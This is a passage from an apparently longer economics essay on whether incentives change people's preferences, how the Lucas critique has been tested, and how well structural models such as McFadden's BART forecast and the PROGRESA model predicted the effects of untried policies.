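The economist Samuel Bowles has argued for decades that policy changes people's tastes. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) survey fifty experiments on whether payments and fines alter people's moral motives. In an earlier version, they called their conclusion a "preference-based analogue to the Lucas Critique". Kranton (2021) makes the same comparison in *The Devil is in the Details*, a review of one of Bowles's books. On this view, an economist who predicts the effect of a subsidy with everything else held equal is mistaken if the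 subsidy changes people's preferences.

### A defence of fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave the classic defence of the usual practice of treating tastes as fixed. They proposed that tastes are stable over time and much the same for everyone, but admitted that nobody could prove this directly and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. They argued that economists stop explaining behaviour when they attribute it to a change in tastes, and that ruling this out makes them keep looking for a change in prices or incomes.

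Their best-known example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attributed this apparent change of taste to skill. They argued that people want appreciation rather than listening time itself, and that they produce it from time and skill, which increases with practice. Suppose an hour is worth 10 to a listener, and that as a beginner she needs two hours to get the appreciation she would get in one with experience. Practice then lowers the price of that appreciation from 20 to 10. If her demand for it has an elasticity of −1.5, she will consume 2.8 times as much and spend 41% more hours listening, although her tastes are the same. With an elasticity of −0.5, she would cut her hours by 29%.

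Heroin works the other way. Each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce, so the price of euphoria rises. If that price doubles and the elasticity of demand for euphoria is −0.5, the user gets 29% less euphoria but takes 41% more heroin. The theory therefore predicts that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only slightly, and the use of beneficially addictive ones a good deal. Stigler and Becker similarly argued that advertising changes people's beliefs, true or false, about what a product will do for them, but leaves their underlying wants unchanged.

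This defence preserves the assumption of fixed tastes, but it doesn't justify treating an estimated demand curve as fixed. If a city gives away concert tickets for a year, the audience will be more skilled listeners by the end and will buy more tickets at the old price. A planner who used last year's demand curve would be wrong whether the cause was skill or taste. To do better, she would need to know how listening builds skill, but she can't observe skill directly. An unobserved skill can also explain almost any change in behaviour after the fact, so the theory is informative only where it makes a prediction that could fail, like the one about taxes.

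The claim that people have similar tastes has less support. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities, and measured their attitudes to risk, their competitiveness and their confidence. They found that these traits differed considerably between people.

### How an incentive can act on motives

Economists usually assume that incentives and moral motives are separable, meaning that a person's response to a payment doesn't depend on how public-spirited she is, and that her public spirit has the same effect on her behaviour whether or not she is paid. The total effect of an incentive is the sum of a direct effect, through costs and benefits, and an indirect effect, through her motives. Under separability the indirect effect is zero. If a payment or fine makes people less willing to act for non-monetary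 reasons, the indirect effect is negative, and economists call this crowding-out. They call a positive indirect effect crowding-in.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes distinguish the effect of an incentive's presence from the effect of its size. In the simplest version of their model, a person's contribution to a shared project is

contribution = *m* + *s* + *v* × (1 + *c* + *k* × *s*)

where *m* is what she would give out of self-interest alone, *s* is the subsidy and *v* is the strength of her moral motive when there is no subsidy. The number *c* captures the effect of the subsidy's presence, so it counts only when *s* is above zero, and *k* captures the effect of each unit of its size.

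Suppose *m* is 5, *v* is 10, *c* is −0.3 and *k* is −0.05. Without a subsidy she contributes 15. A subsidy of 2 lowers her contribution to 13, because it weakens her moral motive by more than it rewards her. A subsidy of 10 raises her contribution to 17, but under separability it would have been 25. An incentive can therefore raise contributions and still crowd out moral motives. To detect crowding out, an experimenter has to know how much people would have given if their motives had stayed the same.

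A 2008 experiment by Bernd Irlenbusch and Gabriele Ruchala allows this comparison. In it, 192 German students contributed to a common project, sometimes with a bonus for the highest contributor. The payoffs were set so that even a selfish player would contribute something.

| Average contribution | No bonus | Bonus of 12 | Bonus of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted for selfish players | 25 | 30 | 50 |
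| Predicted under separability | 37.0 | 42.0 | 62.0 |
| Observed | 37.0 | 38.3 | 53.1 |

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes drew a straight line through the results observed for the two bonuses and extended it towards a bonus of zero. The line implies that a tiny bonus would have produced contributions of 34.6, compared with 37.0 when there was none. On this estimate, the presence of a bonus alone removed about a fifth of what students gave beyond self-interest. The line's slope is also 26% lower than it would be under separability. With the large bonus, contributions fell 8.9 short of the separable prediction. The bonus's presence accounts for about 2.5 of this shortfall and its size for 6.4. This split assumes that the relationship is linear, which the experiment cannot test because a straight line will fit any two points.

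In another experiment, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but a moderate payment made them more willing. Here Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the presence of money reduced willingness by 27%.

Incentives can also strengthen moral motives. Juan Camilo Cárdenas had Colombian villagers play a game that resembled their real problem of sharing a forest or fishery. With no fine, they took 44% less than the amount that would have maximised their own earnings. When there was a small fine for taking too much, they took 55% less than the amount that would have maximised their earnings with the fine included. Raising the fine had almost no further effect. Cárdenas concluded that the fine worked mainly by reminding the villagers that they shared the resource.

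Crowding-out was more common than crowding-in across the fifty experiments, although 31% of them showed some crowding-in. These figures don't indicate how often incentives backfire in ordinary life. Nearly all the experiments involved sharing money or contributing to a common good, so participants had moral motives that incentives could weaken. As Bowles and Polanía-Reyes acknowledge, the results have little bearing on how people shop or clean hotel rooms. The two also cite incentives that worked much as textbooks predict, such as those for American windscreen installers.

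### Late parents in Haifa

The best-known field evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of how often parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late. The contract did not cover late collection.

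At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70 at the time) for each child collected more than ten minutes late. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents paid the centre 1,400 shekels a month. The fine went to the owner, not to the teacher who stayed late. The centres cancelled it at the start of the seventeenth week without giving a reason. The averages below come from the study's weekly counts.

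| Weeks | Policy at the six centres | Late arrivals per week, six centres | Late arrivals per week, four other centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| 5–8 | Fine | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| 9–16 | Fine | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| 17–20 | Fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

In centres with about 34 children each, late pickups rose from roughly 5% of all pickups to 11% under the fine, and they stayed high after the fine was removed. The four centres without a fine showed no such increase, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

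One interpretation is that the fine changed the moral meaning of being late. At first, parents saw the teacher's extra time as a kindness and tried not to abuse it. Once the fine put a price on that time, they felt free to buy as much as they wanted. Gneezy and Rustichini found something similar when they paid students to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than students who earned nothing per answer.

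This interpretation doesn't easily explain the last four weeks of the study, because if people accept free help with restraint, parents should have become more punctual once the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and admitted that needing three norms to explain three facts was not ideal.

Fines have had the expected effect elsewhere. In online surveys that described a similar day-care centre, respondents said they would be late less often if there were a fine, and they returned to their original answers when it ended. But people may behave differently when a real, tired teacher is waiting for them. A French city that fined late parents got a different result from Haifa's. The city had consulted parents, explained the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and set fines that rose with the length of the delay and the parents'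 income. It could also exclude a child as a last resort.

### Explanations with fixed tastes

Gneezy and Rustichini offered a second interpretation, in which parents are selfish throughout and the fine only gives them information. Suppose a parent values an extra 20 minutes at 15 shekels. Before the fine, he thinks each late arrival carries a 1% chance that the centre will expel his child, which would cost him 2,000 shekels. The expected cost is 20 shekels, so he comes on time. When the centre announces a fine of 10 shekels, he concludes that this is the worst it will do, and he comes late. When the centre cancels the fine, he keeps coming late because he still believes the manager is lenient and being late now costs him nothing.

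His tastes never change, and the account covers all three periods. It also fits the gradual increase in lateness in the first weeks of the fine, when parents may have been testing how much the centre would tolerate. In the French city, exclusion was possible, so a fine was not the worst that could happen. Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either interpretation.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole developed the main economic theories of this kind. In their 2003 work, people can infer from an incentive what the person who set it believes about the task or about them. For example, workers may take a generous bonus as a sign that a job is unpleasant. In their 2006 model, which concerns reputation, observers learn less about a person's character from a good deed when she is paid for it, because she may have done it for the money.

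Suppose a donor would need $10 to make up for the time and discomfort of giving blood, and being thought generous is worth $12 to her. If the clinic pays nothing, observers are sure she is being generous, and she donates. If it pays $2, observers think it equally likely that she came for the money, so the esteem is worth only $6 to her. The payment and esteem now total $8, which is less than the $10 she needs, so she stays home. If the clinic pays $5, the total is $11 and she donates again. Her behavior changes even though she values money and esteem exactly as she did before. Richard Titmuss argued in 1971 that payments could undermine such gifts in a different way, by encouraging what he called a market mentality.

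Stigler and Becker could accept this model. They explained fashion by a stable wish for social distinction, which people satisfy in different ways as their surroundings change. On their view, payment only makes donating blood a less effective way to earn distinction.

Several experiments show that people draw conclusions from incentives. Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach had an investor send money to a trustee, who received three times the amount and could return some of it. Investors could threaten a fine if the trustee returned too little. Trustees returned less to investors who made the threat and more to those who could have made it but declined, so they must have been reacting partly to the investor's choice. Only a third of investors declined, and they earned 50% more than the rest.

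In an experiment, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let some employers impose a minimum level of work. Employees who faced a minimum worked less on average, and most said it was a sign of distrust. They were right, because the employers who imposed it had expected much less of them. An employee who withholds goodwill from a distrustful employer may still have a stable taste for returning trust.

In other studies, the experimenter set the incentive rather than another player, so the results are harder to explain by what the incentive reveals about the person who set it. Children under two readily helped an adult reach for an object, but after receiving a toy as a reward, they helped 40% less often. Toddlers seem unlikely to suspect, as an adult might, that a reward signals an unpleasant task. Another explanation is autonomy, since people of any age may enjoy an activity less when someone seems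 to be controlling them.

The wording and timing of a penalty can also matter. In *Fines vs. Fees*, Teixeira (2024) let people take money from another player and charged them the same penalty either as a fee beforehand or as a fine afterwards. The fee significantly reduced the total amount taken, while the fine had no significant overall effect. If people misbehave more freely whenever a penalty looks like a price, the fee should have been less effective than the fine. The result shows that presenting a penalty as a price needn't make people feel permitted to misbehave, though it doesn't refute the Haifa interpretation, which concerned a service that parents might feel entitled to buy.

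### Effects that outlast the incentive

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate two ways in which incentives could affect preferences. State-dependent preferences vary with the situation and revert when it ends, while endogenous preferences are acquired from experience and kept. The two economists, for example, ate more pasta as foreigners living in Italy than they had at home. Their preference is state-dependent if they go back to potatoes when they leave, and endogenous if they keep eating pasta.

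A structural modeller can handle state-dependent preferences by including the incentive's effect on motives in the model. The *v*, *c* and *k* in the earlier formula then serve as structural parameters. Endogenous preferences are harder to handle because *v* itself changes.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe a model by Sung-Ha Hwang and Bowles in which people acquire public spirit partly by copying what seems common. A subsidy makes contributing cheaper, but it also makes contributors look mercenary, so public spirit seems rarer than it is. With suitable numbers, the share *p* of public-spirited people settles where

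0.25 × (perceived share − 0.5) + 0.2/*p* = 0.475 − subsidy

The first term is the pull of the apparent majority, the second is the influence of schools and families, and the right-hand side is the net cost of contributing. Without a subsidy, people perceive the share correctly, and it settles at 40%. A planner who introduces a subsidy of 0.1 and ignores its effect on perceptions will expect the share to rise to 55%. If the subsidy leads people to perceive only 60% of the true share, the actual share rises only to 46%. In a population more inclined to conform, the subsidy could make public spirit less common than before.

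Short experiments can't show this process directly, but in some of them the effects of an incentive lasted after it was removed. In a 2000 experiment by Josef Falkinger and colleagues, Swiss students who had contributed to a common project under an incentive scheme gave 26% less after the scheme ended than students who had never been under it. Benndorf, Rau and Sölch (2019) paid workers for each unit they completed, then replaced this piece rate with a single payment. Performance fell significantly, mainly because some of the men cut their effort sharply. There was no such fall among men who had never worked for the piece rate.

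Stephan Meier studied donations by 11,379 Swiss students to two funds for needy classmates. For one semester, some students' gifts were matched, and those students gave more. In later semesters they were substantially less likely to give, and the scheme's net effect on average donations was slightly negative but not significant. The students might have given earlier than they otherwise would have, as shoppers do during a sale, but Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think this is probably not the explanation.

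Evidence on longer exposure is mostly comparative. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, a 1998 survey by Bowles collected historical, anthropological and psychological studies linking economic structures to the values that parents teach and the personality traits that schools reward. In bargaining experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, generosity varied strongly with the kind of work people did. People from societies that depend on large cooperative hunts, for example, tended to behave differently from people who farm small forest plots alone. This association is consistent with work shaping preferences, but the societies also differ in many other ways, and more generous groups may find it easier to organise a hunt.

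### Telling tastes from beliefs

Rosenberg (2009) notes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* that choices depend on both preferences and expectations. A change in behaviour, such as the persistent lateness in Haifa, therefore does not by itself show which of them changed.

An experiment can help by holding the relevant belief fixed. If crowding-out occurs because an incentive reveals the employer's opinion of the workers, it should disappear when the workers know that a lottery chose the incentive. Likewise, crowding-out that occurs because payment harms a donor's reputation should disappear when nobody can see who donates. A day-care centre could tell parents from the start exactly when it would expel a child, and later introduce a small fine. If lateness still rose, the information explanation would be much weaker. These tests would not show that a taste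 had changed for good unless the effect also continued after the incentive ended, among people whose beliefs about the consequences were the same as before.

A study of bicycle messengers comes closer than most to showing that incentives change tastes themselves. Stephen Burks and colleagues had 139 Swiss and 113 American messengers play a game in which one player chooses whether to cooperate and the other then responds. Among second players whose partner had cooperated, those who received performance pay at work were 12 to 15% more likely to take advantage. They already knew what their partner had done, so pessimism about other people could not have affected what they stood to gain or lose. The game also had no obvious connection with their jobs. But messengers were not randomly assigned to performance pay, and although the researchers restricted the sample to limit self-selection, selfish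 people may still have preferred firms that offered it.

Changed beliefs and changed tastes lead to different predictions and call for different remedies. If the parents in Haifa had learned that the manager was lenient, a credible threat of expulsion should have made them punctual again. If they had stopped feeling obliged to the teacher, the threat might still have worked, but only while the manager was willing to enforce it. If preferences are state-dependent, removing an incentive should quickly restore the old behaviour, but if people acquired new preferences when young, the effects could last for decades.

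Changes in taste can also affect whether a policy is worthwhile. The car owner in the earlier example dislikes the bus by 0.80 a day. Keeping and driving her car costs 2.50 a day, so with a permanent fare of 1 she gains 0.70 by selling it and taking the bus. If each of her rides costs the city 0.90 more than she pays, the fare cut produces a net loss of 0.20. But if riding the bus reduces her dislike to 0.30, her gain rises to 1.20 and the policy produces a net benefit of 0.30.

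If she was wrong about the bus, the second calculation is correct, because the ride was never as unpleasant as she thought and she would have agreed to the policy at the start if she had known that. If her tastes really changed, the fare cut is a failure by her original tastes but a success by the ones it gave her. The mayor could not work out which tastes to use by collecting better data on her behaviour. The same problem would arise for an AI system that changed what its users wanted.

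## Whether policy changes have broken fitted macroeconomic relations

Lucas and Bowles both explained why a fitted relation might fail when policy changes, but not how often this happens or how large the errors are. The best-known suspected case is the American Phillips curve. It fitted well until the end of the 1960s, but then inflation and unemployment rose together. Inflation reached 12% in December 1974, and unemployment reached 9% a month later. A relation can break down around the time that policy changes without policy being the cause. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) describes how the economists whose models Lucas had attacked, such as Lawrence Klein and Alan Blinder, tested whether changes of policy regime could account for the episode and mostly looked for the explanation elsewhere.

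### What a test has to show

In a 1979 article quoted in Sergi's *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote that whether a model is structural is an empirical question. They added that a record of stable parameters would make one sceptical of their theoretical objections. To build such a record, an economist needs a known change in a policy rule, a relation fitted to data from before the change, and a way to tell whether the relation then shifted by more than sampling error could explain.

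Farmer (2002), in *Why Does Data Reject the Lucas Critique?*, sets out a simple model that shows how the usual test works. Today's price level depends on the money supply and on the price level that people expect next period:

price = *α* × expected next price + *β* × money

The central bank's rule is that a fraction *μ* of any rise in money lasts into the next period. If people know the rule, the solution is

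price = *β*/(1 − *αμ*) × money

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5. When *μ* is 0.9, fitting prices to money gives a coefficient of 0.91. If the bank then lets each rise in money fade faster, lowering *μ* to 0.5, people expect lower prices next period and the coefficient falls to 0.67.

Economists first check that *μ* has changed and then look for a matching change in the price equation. If the price equation stays the same, they say that money is super exogenous for it and conclude that Lucas's argument doesn't apply to that equation. In 1992, for example, Carlo Favero and David Hendry reported that a single equation for the demand for money fitted the whole period they studied, even though the rule governing the British money supply had changed.

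Sampling error makes the second step difficult. If the two estimated coefficients each have a standard error of 0.1, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.14. A true fall from 0.91 to 0.67 would then be statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

### What the early tests found

Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's 1976 paper. They found virtually no empirical support for the critique, and numerous studies that refuted it for particular relations. A meta-analysis, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that the apparent support vanished once models with questionable specifications were discounted. That conclusion depends on which specifications count as questionable, but according to both reviews, economists had cited the critique far more often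 than they had confirmed it.

These results don't necessarily mean that people ignore policy. Farmer points out that people may use rules of thumb for a while after a policy regime changes, until they learn better ones from experience. He prefers another explanation, in which many sets of expectations would each be self-fulfilling. In such an economy, the coefficient on money need not depend on *μ*.

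The tests may also have been too weak. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, used a theoretical business-cycle model built so that the critique was quantitatively important. He found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples.

*Forecast Failure, Expectations Formation, and the Lucas Critique* (Hendry, 2000) shows that some breaks are much harder to detect than others. Suppose an economy's growth each quarter is 1 plus half of last quarter's growth, so that growth averages 2%. If the 1 falls to 0.5, average growth falls to 1%, and a forecaster who keeps using the old equation will soon notice that her forecasts are half a point too high every quarter. Suppose instead that growth becomes 1.5 plus a quarter of last quarter's growth. The average is still 2%, so her errors are small and tend to cancel out. Yet a stimulus that adds one point to growth this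 quarter now adds only 0.25 points next quarter, where it used to add 0.5.

In one of Hendry's simulations, with 120 observations and a break halfway through, nearly all the coefficients linking two variables to their past values changed sign. Tests detected the change less than 25% of the time, even using the critical values for a known break date. An economist who fitted one model to the whole period would have given misleading policy advice.

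Hendry concluded that forecasts usually fail because averages shift, and that Lucas's argument was probably irrelevant to these failures. He cited Ericsson and Irons in support, but his simulation weakens their evidence. The test missed three out of four large breaks in the simulation, so it can't show that such breaks are rare.

### How large the shift should be

Another approach is to calculate how far the coefficients should move if Lucas was right. *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (Rudebusch 2002, published in 2005) starts with a small model of output, inflation and interest rates. In the model, the central bank raises its interest rate by a set amount for each point of inflation and by another for each point of the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The table shows the coefficient that links this period's output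 gap to the last one's, calculated with Rudebusch's formula and parameter values for a weak rule (1.1 points for inflation and 0.5 for the output gap) and a strong one (2.5 and 1).

| How much people look ahead | Weak rule | Strong rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Modestly | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| A lot | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Extremely | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Rudebusch considers the last row implausible. In the second and third rows, a large change in the rule moves the coefficient by less than a tenth. The effect is larger if spending is more sensitive to interest rates. Doubling that sensitivity lowers the coefficient in the last row from 0.55 to 0.13.

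He then simulated a more realistic version, with 120 quarters under an early estimate of the Federal Reserve's rule and 120 under a later one. He assumed that people recognised the new rule at once, which should make a break easier to find. He fitted a backward-looking model, which predicts output and inflation from past values alone, to each of 5,000 simulated histories. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate found a break in 6% of histories in the median case, and in at most 15.8%. The average coefficients had hardly changed, so the test's weakness was not the only reason it found so few breaks. Rudebusch criticised Lindé for using policy rules based on the quantity of money and a type of model that tracks real economies poorly.

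Rudebusch's result depends on an adjustment to two of the policy rules estimated for the 1960s and 1970s. Under those rules, the Fed raised interest rates by only 0.81 or 0.86 points for each point of inflation, which made his model unstable. His method requires a stable economy, so he raised both figures to 1.1. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) kept the weak early response. In their model, that response allows many self-fulfilling sets of expectations, and the stronger policy of the 1980s leaves only one.

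This change of policy alters the coefficients and makes the economy less volatile, as the American economy became in the 1980s. Standard stability tests assume that the random errors are equally large before and after the break, and Lubik and Surico show that these tests often miss a real break when the errors have shrunk. After correcting for this, they found that the critique mattered in both simulated and actual American data. Their correction is sound, but the size of the effect in their simulations depends on whether the Fed's policy in the 1970s left expectations unanchored.

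### Whether deep parameters are more stable

Economists who accepted Lucas's argument built forward-looking models, in which households and firms plan ahead. They often call these models' structural parameters "deep". Sergi quotes technical reports from the Bank of Israel and the Swiss National Bank that argue such models are not subject to Lucas's critique.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested whether policy changes had broken fitted relations in quarterly US data from 1966 to 1997. The main policy change they considered was in the autumn of 1979, when Paul Volcker's Fed changed how it operated. An interest-rate equation fitted to earlier data had a typical error of 0.77 before that date and 1.85 after it. Yet only one of the two formal tests they ran on the simpler version of the equation detected a break at the 5% level, even though this is one of the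 most famous policy changes in modern economics.

They then tested whether each model's equations for output and inflation had stayed the same. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an apparent shift at least as large as the one observed if the equations had not changed.

| Model | Correlation of predicted with actual inflation after 1979 | p-value for a break in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 0.35 |
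| Simple forward-looking | −0.90 | below 0.0001 |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.0015 |

The forward-looking models, which were expected to survive a change of policy, appeared less stable than the backward-looking model. But the simple forward-looking model failed only because its constants shifted, and it fitted so badly that a change in its other coefficients would have been hard to see. Correcting for the limited sample raised the third model's p-value to 0.11. The backward-looking model also failed (p = 0.019) when Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely break date instead of assuming one. They concluded that no model is strictly invariant to policy and that economists should test any model before using it for advice.

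This evidence shows that deriving a parameter from a theory of optimal choice doesn't guarantee that it is stable. It doesn't refute Lucas, because a forward-looking model can be unstable when it misdescribes people's tastes or how they form expectations, and their true tastes may still be constant.

One example is the parameter for how often firms change their prices. Many modern models assume that each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter. If the chance is 25%, prices last a year on average. With 2% inflation, a year-old price is about 2% out of date, which a shop might tolerate, but with 20% inflation few shops would wait so long. Goutsmedt and colleagues note that critics constantly attack this assumption for not being invariant to policy. According to Vansteenberghe (2026), in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, the data may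 not limit how rigid prices are, since one careful confidence interval for this parameter had no upper bound. That would make it hard to check whether the parameter has changed.

### Breaks with other causes

A policy change can also break a fitted relation without changing anyone's decision rule. Vansteenberghe credits McLeay and Tenreyro (2020) with showing that the Phillips curve observed in the data flattens as the central bank gets better at stabilising inflation.

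Suppose that

inflation = 0.5 × output gap + cost shock

and that changes in demand also move the output gap. Demand shocks and cost shocks are unrelated and have the same variance. If the central bank does nothing, an economist who fits inflation to the output gap will correctly find a slope of 0.5. Now suppose the bank cancels 40% of every demand shock and lowers output by 0.2 points for each point that a cost shock adds to inflation. High inflation now tends to coincide with low output, and this exactly offsets the true relation, so the fitted slope is zero. A government that took the flat line at face value might think a boom would be free of inflation. But raising output by 2 points would still raise inflation by 1.

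Vansteenberghe treats this as the Lucas critique visible in the data, and a policymaker who relies on the fitted line does make the error that the critique describes. But expectations play no part in the example and the true slope never changes, so the mechanism is closer to Haavelmo's banks, whose own rule produced a misleading link between interest rates and prices.

Coefficients can drift without any change in policy, so drift alone is weak evidence that a policy rule has changed. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, study models that relate several economic variables to their own past values. They prove that, under the assumptions economists usually make about outside shocks, the coefficients of these models drift if and only if the underlying economy is non-linear. A straight line fitted to a curve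 changes slope as the economy moves along the curve, as in the earlier tax example. In American data, most of the drift followed a few common factors, which moved closely with measures of uncertainty and of finance's contribution to the economy.

### Small interventions and combined shocks

A central bank that wants to raise interest rates slightly for a quarter or two may not need to settle whether policy changes break fitted relations. Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that some interventions are "modest", meaning too small to make people think that the policy rule has changed. A fitted model can then predict the effect by treating the intervention as an ordinary policy surprise.

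Suppose the Fed's quarterly departures from its rule are random, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points. A departure of 0.25 points or more in a given direction would happen in about one quarter out of six, so people would infer little from one. Eight departures in a row of at least 0.5 points, all in the same direction, would happen by chance less than once in a trillion. People would conclude long before the eighth that the Fed had adopted a new rule.

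Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, ran into this limit when they calculated how the Fed should have set interest rates over the eight quarters from the start of 2006. Their method required large surprises in consecutive quarters, which they acknowledge makes it less credible that the public would be surprised each time. Keeping interventions modest also doesn't help with the new policy rules that concerned Lucas.

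McKay and Wolf (2023), whose method Kitagawa and Martinalli also use, found a way to combine several kinds of policy shock to predict the effects of a proposed rule. Suppose an economist has measured two shocks. An unexpected rise in interest rates adds 1 point this quarter and 0.5 next quarter, and lowers inflation now by 0.4 points. An announcement that rates will be 1 point higher next quarter, with no change today, lowers inflation now by 0.6 points. A proposed rule would add 1 point in both quarters. The first shock plus half of the second produces that path, so inflation now should fall by 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 points. An economist who used only the first shock, and assumed another surprise next quarter would add the remaining half point, would predict a fall of 0.4 points now, because the public would not yet know about the extra rise.

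The method allows for changed expectations without requiring a full account of tastes and technology. McKay and Wolf prove that it works for a large class of linear models if the economist can measure enough distinct shocks. In practice, few are available. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three for an eight-quarter path, too few to determine the expected interest rate at every date. Their results also depended heavily on the assumption about expectations. When they treated their estimates as exact, the recommended path was substantially tighter than actual policy if each move came as a surprise, but it changed shape and sign if the Fed announced its plans in advance. If the economy is as non-linear as Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues suggest, adding shocks together will also become less accurate as the policies get larger.

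### What evidence would settle the matter

More tests on the same American data are unlikely to end the dispute, because most of them rely on a single change of policy around 1979, when the volatility of the economy also changed. Several countries that adopted new rules on different, publicly announced dates would provide better evidence. Economists would have to state in advance how far each coefficient should move, and simulate their tests to check that they could detect a shift of that size. Surveys of what households and firms expected would help distinguish Lucas's explanation from the others. If the coefficients moved as predicted but expectations did not change, something other than a revised view of policy must have moved the coefficients.

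Even then, Haavelmo's warning about changes that have never happened would still apply. Vansteenberghe takes from the economist John Cochrane a further difficulty that no amount of data removes. In standard models, inflation stays low partly because people believe the central bank would react forcefully if inflation began to run away. As long as they believe this, inflation doesn't run away, so no one observes what the bank would have done.

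## How well structural models have forecast untried policies

Macroeconomists have mostly had one policy change to debate, while economists who study transport, schools, pay and mergers have had more. Several in these fields have fitted a structural model to data from before a change and compared its forecast with what happened. The comparison is most convincing if the forecaster committed to a number before anyone knew the outcome and a simpler model attempted the same forecast, but few cases meet both conditions.

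### The BART forecast

The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), an electric railway around San Francisco, opened in the early 1970s. At the time, planners relied on gravity models, which divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones rises with their size and falls with the travel time between them. Daniel McFadden thought these models were too coarse to predict demand for a new kind of transport, so he modelled the choices of individual commuters. He recalled in ACCESS Magazine (2002) that the official forecast for BART's share of journeys to work was about 15%, while his team forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%.

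*A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models* (Train, 1977) gives a less flattering account of the same project. Before BART opened, the researchers surveyed 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or drove to a bus. They used a logit model to estimate how much each extra minute of riding, walking or waiting, and each extra cent of cost, reduced an option's appeal. To forecast demand for BART, Train put its fares and travel times into the model. For features the model didn't measure, such as comfort, he assumed that walking to BART was like walking to a bus and that driving to BART was like driving to a bus. He then compared the forecasts with the choices of about 635 workers interviewed after BART opened.

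| Way of getting to work | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| All BART, after dropping the walking option | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The model predicted that about 48 people in the sample would walk to BART, but only four did. Train removed those four people and the walking option, then recalculated the shares, which produced the last row. His recalculated shares for driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus also match the ones in McFadden's article, so the famous 6.3% almost certainly comes from this calculation. With every option included, the same model overestimated BART's share by about 80%, which was still closer than the official forecast.

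Dropping the option was a reasonable way to find out which part of the model had failed, but a planner in 1972 could not have done it, because nobody yet knew which option to drop. The near-perfect match was also partly luck, since the actual share is based on 39 BART passengers and sampling error alone would typically move it by about one percentage point.

Train considered several possible causes of the overestimate of public transport use. One was a known weakness of the logit formula, which assumes that a new option takes customers from all the existing ones in proportion to their shares. If 60% of commuters drive and 40% take the bus, and the city adds a second bus line identical to the first, the formula predicts that driving will fall to 43%, but most of the new line's passengers would probably come from the old one. Two models without this weakness still overestimated total use of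 public transport by 35% and 22%, compared with 37% for the logit, so the weakness was not the main cause. Another possible cause was that some of the walking times were wrong, because the researchers had taken them from a plan of the 1980 bus network.

The largest error came from something about walking to BART that the bus data could not capture. Train found no significant difference between how commuters valued a minute on a train and a minute on a bus. The values they placed on travel time seem to have carried over to the new railway, but the assumption about its unmeasured features did not hold. *Further evidence on the temporal stability of disaggregate travel demand models* supports this reading, using other surveys from before and after the opening. It reports that the earlier coefficients still held and that the model's predictions were generally accurate once it had been updated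 to account for BART.

### School subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. Payments averaged about a quarter of family income. For the evaluation, a lottery assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a comparison group. Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model of Child Schooling and Fertility*, used the experiment to test a model of how parents decide whether to have another child and whether to send each child to school, to work or neither. They fitted the model to data on families in the comparison villages and on families in the programme villages before payments began, and held back the data on the programme villages after payments began.

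Nobody in these data had received a school subsidy, and school fees did not vary, so Todd and Wolpin used variation in children's wages. Suppose a 14-year-old could earn 400 pesos a month. His parents give up 400 by sending him to school, but only 250 if the government pays them 150 for his attendance. Apart from being slightly richer, they should behave like parents whose child can earn 250. This reasoning is similar to Marschak's forecast of an untried tax, and it fails if parents treat a government grant differently from a child's wages. A team led by Orazio Attanasio allowed for such a difference, but needed data from families already receiving the grant to estimate it.

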